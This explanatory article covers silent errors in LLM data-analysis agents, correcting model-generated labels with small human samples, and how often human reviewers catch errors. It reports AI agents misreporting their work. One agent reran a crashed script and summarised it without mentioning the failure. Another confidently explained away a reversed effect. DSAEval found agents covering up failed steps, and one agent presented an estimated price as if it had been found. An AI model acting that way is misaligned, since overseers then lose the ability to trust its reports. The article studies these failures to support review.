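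In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured how often a correct answer comes from a database query with a faulty structure. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev and got 20 right. For 11 of those 20, the query failed a check of its structure, for instance by omitting operations the question required. Some of the 11 may have been sound, since the check relied on the benchmark's reference queries and Jin and Zhu found faults in about half of that benchmark. But a query that leaves out a needed filter can return the right answer on current data and fail when the data change.

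Wu and colleagues suggest that language models copy what a plan describes more reliably than they obey an instruction to omit something. The plan's instruction to split each eye's follow-up into intervals may also have contributed to the mistake, because analysts usually do that to handle variables that change over time, such as the number of injections so far.

### More rows and a better score

One Cowork run used Python instead of R and split the follow-up too finely. It produced 83,088 rows of intervals, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis.

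The model's *concordance* then rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases in which a model correctly predicts which one reaches the event first, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The extra rows made the model look better than it was. Errors like this are especially hard to catch because nobody has a reason to open the code when the score is good. Checking the row count would have revealed the error.

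The same run also reversed the effect of starting vision on the second outcome, how long an eye keeps its 70 letters. The agent reported that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated with shorter duration", and confidently explained the supposed paradox instead of looking for a fault in the code.

The direction of an effect is easy to misread in survival analysis. A hazard ratio above 1 is good news when the event is reaching 70 letters but bad news when the event is falling below 70, so readers need to know which event was analysed.

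### One result on two scales

Five of the runs with only an aim reported a hazard ratio of 1.075, which looks very different from 1.434. It is the same result in a different unit. In a Cox model, the rate at which eyes reach the event at time *t* is

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

where *x* is the number of letters at the start, *h*₀ is the baseline rate and *β* is the strength of the effect. One more letter multiplies the rate by $e^{\beta}$, which these runs estimated at 1.075. Five more letters multiply it by

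$$e^{5\beta} = (e^{\beta})^5 = 1.075^5 \approx 1.44$$

Eye doctors usually quote the effect for five letters, so a doctor who assumed that unit would read the per-letter figure of 1.075 as almost no effect. Adding 7.5% five times to convert it would give 1.375, which is wrong because each letter multiplies the rate. Software can do the conversion, but only a person who knows the field will recognise that it is needed.

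### Good plans and unfaithful code

Two of the best plans that the agent wrote for itself led to some of the worst code. In one Chat plan, the agent proposed measuring vision in steps of five letters, but its script sorted vision into categories and crashed. The agent corrected the script, reran it and summarised the second run without mentioning the first. One Cowork plan excluded the number of injections, but the code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan produced the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

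Nine plans are too few to show how plan quality and code quality are related in general, but they do show that a reviewer who approves the plan still needs to check the code. The researchers' detailed plan helped with the cohort, but its instruction about injections had no effect on the formula. Vague wording also did harm when one of the agent's own plans said that the injection count "may be used" and the code left it out.

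The agent also rarely tested its assumptions without being asked. A Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same over time. If the shop's discount brought customers back in the first week and did nothing afterwards, a single ratio would blend two different effects. None of the original runs tested this assumption, and only one mentioned it. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The article gives this figure both for a test of this assumption and for a test of overlap between variables. A plan should therefore name the diagnostics it requires.

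In the published analysis, several variables failed the test of constant hazard ratios, and the script did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. Matching the published numbers is therefore good evidence that the agent followed the same method, but weaker evidence that the method was right.

The study covers one model, which Anthropic has since replaced, and one dataset that researchers had already cleaned. Three runs of each kind are too few to show how often such errors occur. Newer models may make fewer of them, while messier data would probably cause more. The study's account of the injection count also isn't fully consistent, because a note under the results table describes the count as a required variable that the agent handled wrongly. This inconsistency doesn't affect the findings about the lost eyes, the surplus rows and the reversed effect.

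### Silent errors in business data

Similar mistakes occur in non-medical tests. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. Of the 580 runs that scored zero on three benchmarks, 405 (70%) delivered a wrong answer that looked normal. In one task, an agent had to place two top-five lists side by side but joined them without matching the ranks, which produced 25 rows instead of five. In another, a join kept only records with a match in both tables and silently lost a whole year.

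Yan and colleagues' system, RADAR, checks each operation as the agent proposes it. RADAR rejects a join of two lists that has no matching condition. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if it has a complete list of the countries in the column and that list contains only "USA" and "Canada". If the list is incomplete, RADAR allows the filter, because "United States" might appear elsewhere in the column.

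With the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR produced 289 silent errors on 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Mistakes in transforming data, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, but mistakes in choosing which data to include fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The difference makes sense because software can work out that joining two five-row lists shouldn't produce 25 rows, but the right choice of customers or dates depends on what the question means.

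Many errors come from mistaking what a row stands for. In an example from *GROUND* (2026), a query should have counted repair orders but counted the lines within them, so an order with three lines counted three times. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) describes models that add up rows for "male", "female" and "total", which doubles the population. Other errors come from missing filters. When a regional manager in the *GROUND* test asked for last month's service revenue, the model's query did not filter for closed orders, retail customers or her region.

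*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) points out that wrong queries like these look just like correct ones. That is true for someone who sees only the SQL, but a person who knows that the company counts only closed orders can spot the missing condition in seconds.

Agents that build financial spreadsheets also make mistakes with units and comparisons. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 101 tasks that required building a workbook from scratch. The best agent passed 16% of them, although a pass also required good layout and formatting. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, fewer than 60% of the agents' workbooks had accurate numbers. One mistake was to pay staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Another was to compare actual gross profit that included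 other operating income with budgeted gross profit that didn't. The difference between those two figures is meaningless even if each is calculated correctly.

An answer can also be incomplete. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) asked agents 70 questions about professional workbooks. For one question, the agent had to list the tenancies whose rent would change. The model Muse Spark 1.3 missed three that qualified only because of a break clause on another sheet, where a filter hid one of the three. Checking the list line by line wouldn't have revealed the gap, because every tenancy on it could have been right. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met all the criteria in 38.3% of attempts. The researchers chose tasks that earlier models had failed, so this figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary spreadsheet work.

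### Charts that contradict expectations

Analysts often find faults by looking at a chart, so it matters whether agents can do the same. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered well-known datasets and asked models to plot them. They reversed the horsepower column in a table of cars, so the chart showed more powerful cars travelling further on a gallon of fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the usual relationship, in which more powerful cars travel less far.

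The models could read charts well enough when the columns had neutral names. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) reports the same problem in the next generation of models, which misread a chart of diamond prices after the researchers inverted the relationship between price and weight.

This weakness has since shrunk a great deal. Posit (2026), the data-science software company where Couch and Altman work, reports that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is probably more capable than its score suggests, because in almost all of its failures a safety filter had passed the request to an older model.

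Posit then made a harder test from faults found in real data, such as a stuck sensor, a bad join or mixed units. In one chart, a few patients' cholesterol values lie exactly on a straight line because someone had filled them in with estimates. Posit reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 16% in July 2026. They usually caught the same kind of fault when it was more pronounced, which suggests they couldn't make out the subtle ones. Posit believes an attentive analyst would do well on this test, but that is a judgement rather than a measured score, and the company sells an assistant designed to keep the analyst involved.

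The models sometimes added a fitted line to a chart without being asked, and in those cases they were much less likely to detect the fault. A reviewer should therefore see the raw points before any fitted line.

### Seven checks, in order

These cases suggest a sequence of checks. It starts with the data, because a bad join corrupts every figure calculated from it, and ends with the text. The checks assume that the specification and the source tables are right.

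| Check | What software can run | What a person must know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Row counts at each join | Count rows and distinct records before and after, and list any that vanished or multiplied | What one row stands for, and which losses are legitimate |
| 2. Totals against an independent source | Compare the totals and flag a difference above a set limit | Whether the source is truly independent and uses the same definition |
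| 3. Boundary cases | Count the records exactly on each limit, and rerun with them in and out | Which side of the limit they belong on |
| 4. Denominators and units | Show the numerator, denominator and unit of every rate | Which group the rate should describe, and which unit readers will assume |
| 5. Model formula against plan | Compare the variables in the code with those the plan includes and excludes, and run the planned diagnostics | Why the plan excludes a variable, whether a departure is justified, and what a failed diagnostic means |
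| 6. Direction of effect | Compare the direction with a prediction written beforehand, and plot the raw data | Which event the number counts, and whether a surprise is plausible |
| 7. Text against log | Match each number to the output of the final script, and rerun that script | Whether the words claim more than the numbers support |

The first check needs only one line of SQL, run before and after the join:

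```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(DISTINCT order_id), SUM(amount) FROM orders_joined;
```

For the shop customer with the £600 total, counting the rows and orders and adding up the amounts gives 4 rows, 4 orders and £200 before the join, and 12 rows, 4 orders and £600 after it. Software can flag the jump from 4 rows to 12, but someone has to know that the shop wanted one row per order. In the eye study, the expected number of rows was roughly one per eye plus one for each change in a tracked value. A program could have calculated that number and rejected the 83,088 rows.

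A dashboard that reads the same table as the agent is a poor comparison for the second check, because it will repeat the table's faults. The shop could use its card processor's statement instead. Agents rarely point out such conflicts themselves. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) damaged tables so that they no longer supported an answer, then scored models on whether they refused to answer or asked for clarification. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 24 out of 100, and models rarely detected contradictory records.

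The boundary check is often quick. If no order is exactly £50, "above £50" and "£50 or more" give the same count. If 400 orders are exactly £50, the director can choose the right wording by recalling what the offer promised. Checking denominators takes longer, because a rate can be precise and still describe the wrong group. For example, "20% of customers came back" could refer to everyone who received the discount or only to those who opened the email.

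Software can compare a formula with a plan only if it can read the plan. Dutta and Moharir propose a short structured record of the tables, joins, filters, numerator and denominator, which a program can compare with the query. Asking the model to write this record first didn't help much by itself. With the record, 11 of the model's 24 correct answers still had faulty queries, compared with 11 of 20 without it. The benefit comes from comparing the record with the code and withholding the answer when they disagree. This check finds departures from the plan but doesn't test whether another analyst could defend a different model.

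The director has to predict the direction of an effect before seeing the result, because people can explain almost any result once they have seen it. She might write that she expects the discount to bring more lapsed customers back. If the analysis shows the opposite, the reviewer should check how the two groups were coded and look at the raw data before anyone offers a reason. The result may still be correct, since some discounts do put customers off, so a failed prediction justifies investigating the result but not rejecting it.

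The last check covers claims as well as numbers. Most of the agent's summaries in the eye study copied the figures in its logs correctly, but only 8 of the 17 longer write-ups were fully satisfactory. One write-up declared a drug superior on an outcome where the original study had found no difference. Dutta and Moharir describe a simpler mismatch, in which the text states that trial accounts were excluded, but the query includes them. *DSAEval* (2026) found that agents sometimes cover up failed steps or report results that their runs don't support. The reviewer also needs the log of the final script, as the undisclosed rerun after the crash shows.

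The expected values for these checks should come from the specification, not from the agent's code. Posit's developers note that a programming agent can improve its own software by writing and running tests, but that in data analysis it is often unclear whether a result is correct. An agent that has misread "from £50" as "above £50" can write a test with the same mistake, and its code will pass.

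## How many human labels are needed when a model labels the data?

Rerunning a script can't show whether the labels it counts are right, and language models now write many of those labels. Suppose the shop has 10,000 help-desk messages and the director wants to know what share are complaints. A model reads each message and writes "complaint" or "other" in a new column, which the analyst uses like any other column. Researchers label tweets, party manifestos and company reports the same way.

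The main attraction of labelling with a model is its low cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a label cost 8.3 cents from a crowdworker and 0.1 cents from GPT-5.2. At those rates, the shop would pay $830 for people to label every message, or $10 for the model.

### How accurate labels can give a false result

Suppose the director also asks whether customers with the discount complain more. In this invented example, the shop has 1,000 messages from customers with the discount and 1,000 from those without it, and 20% of each group are complaints. The model makes few mistakes, but it mislabels polite questions about discount codes as complaints. It wrongly marks 100 messages from the discount group, which raises that group's measured rate to 30%. In the other group, it wrongly marks ten messages as complaints and misses ten real ones, so the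 measured rate stays at 20%.

The model labels 94% of the messages correctly, but its errors create a false gap of 10 percentage points. A standard significance test would put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a million. Labelling more messages with the model would make the false gap look even more certain.

The condition that fails here, as stated in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), is that the model's errors must average zero for every combination of the variables under study. An overall accuracy score doesn't test this. Errors unrelated to those variables are less dangerous. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), they usually make real differences look smaller, while systematic errors can push a result in either direction.

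### Wrong conclusions from model labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, the largest measurement of this problem, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies. For each task, they split the texts into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and tested whether a label was more common in one group. They ran each of 2,361 such tests with human labels and again with model labels. They counted the model-label result as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in the direction of the difference or in whether it was statistically significant.

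| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. This gives equal weight to tests with and without a real difference, so the result is not quite the share of all tests that gave a wrong conclusion. The measure is also strict, because a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion. The rate of false differences reached nearly 70% where the result from human labels had only just missed significance. But errors were also common far from that threshold, and some models that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure for a task still had a risk of 50%.

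A researcher who tries several models and prompts can often find a combination that gives a wrong result. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of tests. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3%. Some false results are to be expected from 90 or more combinations per task (18 models with at least five prompts each), but the seven best models alone could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of tests.

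Prompt style, meaning how detailed the prompt was and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. This is consistent with the other result, because rewording a prompt can change the conclusion even if no style reliably makes it correct.

With 100 human labels and no model, false differences fell to about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised them back to at least 30%. Statistical corrections reduced false differences to as little as 5%, but they raised missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. A correction can remove the model's bias without making a small sample as informative as a large one. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

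### Do newer models avoid the problem?

GPT-4o is now old, and the evidence on newer models comes from narrower studies. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models score the same work tasks for exposure to AI. The average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. County-level estimates based on these scores were either negative and statistically significant or positive and insignificant, depending on the model.

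A model's consistency is little reason to trust its labels, because the results can still depend on how the task is designed. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) found that a model given the same task design repeatedly nearly always produced the same labels for tweets. But when they changed the design in reasonable ways, the estimated share of offensive or hateful tweets varied by up to 5.7 percentage points. It varied by about 3 points across five versions of the task for human labellers.

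Other results are more encouraging. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) found that model labels met both their reliability standards on data from three published articles. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to a set-up in advance and run it on the next model released. Six of seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the older model did not produce one on the new model. Many false results therefore depend on the quirks of a particular model, but changing models doesn't remove all of them.

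### Correcting the model's percentage

The shop can use a small hand-labelled sample to correct the model's percentage. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives this method its name and shows that it produces valid confidence intervals however good or bad the model is.

Let $f_i$ be 1 if the model calls message $i$ a complaint and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y_i$ be the label a person would give. Over all $N$ messages, the average human label equals the average model label plus the average difference between them:

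$$\bar{y} = \bar{f} + \overline{(y - f)}$$

The shop knows $\bar{f}$, because the model has labelled everything. It doesn't know the average difference, but it can estimate that from a random sample $S$ of $n$ messages that people label by hand:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}(y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model calls 30% of the 10,000 messages complaints. People then label 400 of them.

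| | People: complaint | People: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: complaint | 88 | 36 | 124 (31%) |
| Model: other | 12 | 264 | 276 |
| Total | 100 (25%) | 300 | 400 |

In the sample, the model's figure is 31% and the human figure is 25%, so the model overstates complaints by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

Its uncertainty depends mostly on how often the model and the people disagree. The difference $y - f$ is −1 for the 9% of messages that the model wrongly called complaints, +1 for the 3% that it missed, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is $0.09 + 0.03 - 0.06^2 = 0.1164$. The model's own labels have a variance of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The 95% margin is therefore

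$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1164}{400} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points either way. (This is slightly cautious, because it ignores the fact that the 400 messages are among the 10,000.) The 400 human labels alone would give 25%, with a margin of 4.2 points. The uncorrected 30% would have a margin of only 0.9 points, so it would look the most precise of the three while probably being wrong.

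The model helps, but only modestly, since about 600 human labels alone would give the same precision as 400 with the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies every model label by a number $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the model. The best value for the shop is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 24.4% with a margin of 3.0 points. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 780 of them. If the model's labels were useless, the best $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the shop would lose almost nothing by trying them.

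### How many is enough?

The number of human labels needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. The rough numbers below assume the shop's error rates and the simple correction.

| Margin either way | Human labels needed with the model | Human labels needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 185 | 290 |
| 3 points | 545 | 800 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 1,800 |

The total number of messages hardly affects how many labels the shop needs. With a million messages, 400 labels would still give a margin of 3.3 points. This is a reason to be wary of rules that set the number of labels as a percentage of the data. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5–10% of the documents, while *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites evidence that about 1% is enough to validate a classifier. For 10,000 messages, these rules give from 100 to 1,000 labels.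 For a million, they give from 10,000 to 100,000, far more than the shop needs to estimate one percentage.

*Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) compared fixed samples of 80 to 500 human labels from 1,000 videos and found that 100 to 200 were enough for reasonably stable estimates. That seems a sensible minimum for a rough overall figure.

Comparing two groups takes more labels. If half of the shop's messages come from customers with the discount and the error rates are the same in both groups, 400 labels give a margin of about 7 points on the difference between the groups. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 820 labels. The shop could label 100 messages first to see how often the model and the people disagree, and then work out how many more it needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for this kind of planning.

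### Corrected labels in a regression

Analysts often want to relate a label to several variables at once, such as the discount, the customer's age and the month. *Design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, makes a similar correction to each document's label before the regression. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, write the corrected label as

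$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

where $\hat{g}_i$ is the predicted label, $Y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the document had of entering the sample.

In the shop's example, every message had a 4% chance of being hand-labelled, so each disagreement counts 25 times. If the model's label serves as the prediction, the 36 false complaints each get a value of 1 − 25 = −24, and the 12 missed complaints each get 25. All the other messages keep the model's label, so the values add up to 3,000 − 900 + 300 = 2,400, which is 24% of 10,000. A value of −24 makes no sense for a single message, but the errors cancel out in an average or a regression. In practice, DSL learns $\hat{g}$ from the hand-labelled documents and predicts each document's label with a version trained without that document's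 human label.

The correction doesn't show which of the unread messages are complaints. If the shop wants to apologize to everyone who complained, it still has to rely on the model's individual labels or have people read the messages.

### Why the sample must be random and blind

Both methods assume that people label a random sample of the documents. If staff pick messages that look odd, the model's error rate in the sample may be much higher than in the rest, and nobody can calculate by how much. Messages can have different chances of being selected, but every chance must be above zero and recorded. For example, the shop could label a random 20% of the messages the model was unsure about and a random 2% of the others.

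The sample should also exclude any messages the shop used to improve the prompt. If someone rewrites the prompt until the model agrees with people on 400 messages, the model will probably agree with them less often on the other 9,600.

The labellers shouldn't see the model's answer, because it may influence theirs. Suppose seeing it led them to accept half of the model's mistakes. The sample would then show 18 false complaints and 6 missed ones, and the corrected estimate would be 27% instead of 24%. The estimate would be further from the truth but look more precise, with a margin of 2.5 points instead of 3.5, because the labellers would disagree with the model less often.

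### The 198 segments

A study of financial analysts shows how hard it is to judge a model's labels from a small check. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) examined what happened after FactSet, a supplier of financial data, launched an AI platform in December 2023. They used GPT-4o-mini to list the sources, topics and methods in tens of thousands of analysts' reports. They found that reports using FactSet had 40% more distinct sources after the launch, relative to other reports, and that forecast errors rose by 59%. The forecast error figure uses recorded earnings forecasts, so it depends much less on the model's labels.

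To check the labels, two students examined 198 randomly chosen segments of the reports alongside the model's output. One judged 157 completely correct and the other 182. They agreed that 145 were, which is 73.23%. The 95% margin on that figure is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7323 \times 0.2677}{198}} \approx 0.062$$

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 79%. A segment contained about eight items on average, and a single mistake made the whole segment count as wrong. Item by item, the model did better. The share of wrong or missing items was 2.8% for sources, 10.8% for topics and 8.7% for methods.

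Xue and colleagues regard 73.23% as a conservative figure, but the students' answers make that less certain.

| | Student 2: correct | Student 2: not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1: correct | 145 | 12 |
| Student 1: not fully correct | 37 | 4 |

They agreed on 149 segments, or 75.3%. But two people who each approve most segments will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

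$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.753 - 0.746}{1 - 0.746} \approx 0.03$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be misleadingly low when most items fall into one category, but the two students also found fault with the same segment only 4 times, and chance alone would produce about 3. Some of their objections concerned ambiguous cases, such as whether "COVID impact" is a topic about the company or about the economy. Both students may also have missed some of the same errors, especially as they were looking at the model's answers.

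Whether the errors differ between the groups matters more for the study's conclusion. The model was right on 72.06% of segments from reports that used FactSet and 73.85% of the others, a difference that Xue and colleagues report as not significant. But the percentages imply only 68 and 130 segments, so the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, and a sizeable gap is still possible. The study's main estimate also depends on whether accuracy changed more for FactSet reports than for others after the launch, and comparing accuracy by year and by FactSet use separately doesn't test that.

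A second count of topics, which used word statistics instead of a language model, provides better support. It showed a 16% rise linked to FactSet, so GPT-4o-mini's mistakes are probably not the only cause of the increase.

### When people disagree about the label

When two students can disagree this much, the value of correcting a model towards human labels depends on why people disagree.

Human labellers are sometimes careless, and even random mistakes can shift a percentage. If labellers get 5% of messages wrong at random, a true complaint rate of 24% will appear to be 26.6%, because there are more ordinary messages to mislabel than complaints. The usual safeguard is to have two people label each document separately and a third, the *adjudicator*, settle their disagreements. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) used tweets that two trained assistants had labelled in this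 way. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.63 for the tweet's stance on an American internet law to 0.88 for whether the tweet was relevant.

Adjudicating every document is expensive, so Chew and Williams extend DSL to samples in which an expert reviews only some of the human labels. The expert has to review some cases where the two labellers agreed, since both could be wrong. In simulations, the extension reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

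High agreement among human labellers doesn't show that a model can replace them. Baumann and colleagues found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from model labels. However, they had already removed texts on which the labellers disagreed, so many tasks had little disagreement left to compare.

Other disagreements are real differences of opinion. People may reasonably differ on whether a message is rude, and a majority vote would hide that. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) treats the spread of human answers as the quantity to estimate. For the shop, this could mean reporting that 30% of readers find a message rude instead of labelling it "not rude". Models can help find the messages people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave each model 64 versions of a prompt, and the labels generally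 changed more on texts where people disagreed. The shop could send messages whose labels change between prompts to several readers.

A model's estimate of what a group thinks can be more accurate than one person's label. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's labels. The shop would need labels from its own customers to know whether that holds for them. It also has to choose whose view to measure, because support staff might call 24% of the messages complaints while the customers who wrote them would say 35%, and both figures can be correct.

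## Do reviewers find the errors?

Most of the checks for silent errors still rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. Researchers were measuring how often people notice errors, mostly in spreadsheets, long before language models wrote queries. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) covers nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets and found, on average, 60% of the errors. People fill in 95% to 99% of cells correctly, so they are much better at avoiding mistakes than at finding them. They are especially bad at noticing omissions, such as a cost that nobody included.

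*Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that inspectors in such experiments looked at every formula, so they missed errors in cells they had examined. Working in groups helps. For software, one inspector finds 40% to 60% of errors and a group finds 70% to 80%. Two people who each found 60% independently would find 84% between them, which is more than groups find and suggests that people tend to miss some of the same errors.

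Many of these experiments used errors that the researchers had planted. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), 33 people inspected spreadsheets containing 97 errors that other people had made naturally. They found about half, similar to the share people find when errors are planted. Two auditing programs flagged fewer than 1% of the same errors, although such programs had found 50% to 80% of planted errors in earlier tests. Most of the natural errors (84%) were planning errors, where the person building the spreadsheet had the wrong calculation in mind, and the programs had no rule for those.

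### Analysts checking an AI's analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data-analysis experience at a software company check analyses from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early tool that wrote and ran code. In one analysis, the AI had counted the units customers returned, but the question was about distinct products. The participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error. They usually began by reading the explanation or the code to see what the AI had done. Once they noticed a possible problem, they turned to the data more often.

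Ordinary knowledge and looking at the rows both helped participants find errors. One participant noticed that *Jurassic World* isn't a Bollywood film, and another saw that a list of top Nivea products left out a brand called Nivea Men. But one participant used the AI's explanation and code, along with the raw data, to work out what to expect. That expectation was wrong in the same way as the answer, so the two matched and the participant approved the answer. Gu and colleagues wanted to describe how people check, so they don't report a success rate.

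*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) calls it circular to judge a model's code by the model's own explanation. Most of the scientists in that study were confident that they could verify the code, but their logs contained several cases where they hadn't verified it.

Business users may find checking harder still. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. They saw a plain-English account of the methods and results, but not the code. A note on every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

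Even so, they caught no flaw consistently, and nobody caught some of the flaws that could have led to a bad decision. One analysis was supposed to look for the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, a flaw that takes no statistics to spot. The pricing flaw is clear, but some of the others are debatable. Virk and Liu count the AI's omission of variables for the delayed effect of marketing as a flaw, but another analyst might call it a reasonable simplification.

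There is less evidence about database queries. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) could not establish from its data whether people who know SQL catch a query that is wrong but raises no error, and proposed planting some to find out. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, watched 16 people debug queries with and without a model. The participants trusted the model but limited its role by withholding context, and they varied in how much they delegated to it. But a person who is debugging already suspects that the query is broken, unlike the sales director who sees a plausible count of active customers.

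### Three studies of people overseeing an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The tasks were web searches and orders, not statistical analyses, so the studies are only indirect evidence about data work.

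In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser. Participants working with the agent got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when adding a pizza to a shopping cart, 5 of 10 when listing a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 when working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. An estimated figure looks just like one the agent has found. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer.

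The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They used each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. They also took longest with the checklist, almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

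In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this interface with the agent's usual one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Usual display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
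| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when they found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*Hedges' g* expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual results vary. It includes a small correction for small samples. When participants found an error, the standard deviation of their times was about 61.7 seconds, and the correction was 0.968, so

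$$g = \frac{229.6 - 270.8}{61.7} \times 0.968 \approx -0.65$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The new interface therefore had a medium effect on how fast people found errors, almost no effect on accuracy, and a large effect on how sure they were when they missed an error. The study was small, so the intervals are wide. The interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it.

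The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each display. On these figures, the new interface didn't help them find more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. The 54% catch rate is close to that of the spreadsheet inspectors, though the tasks are very different.

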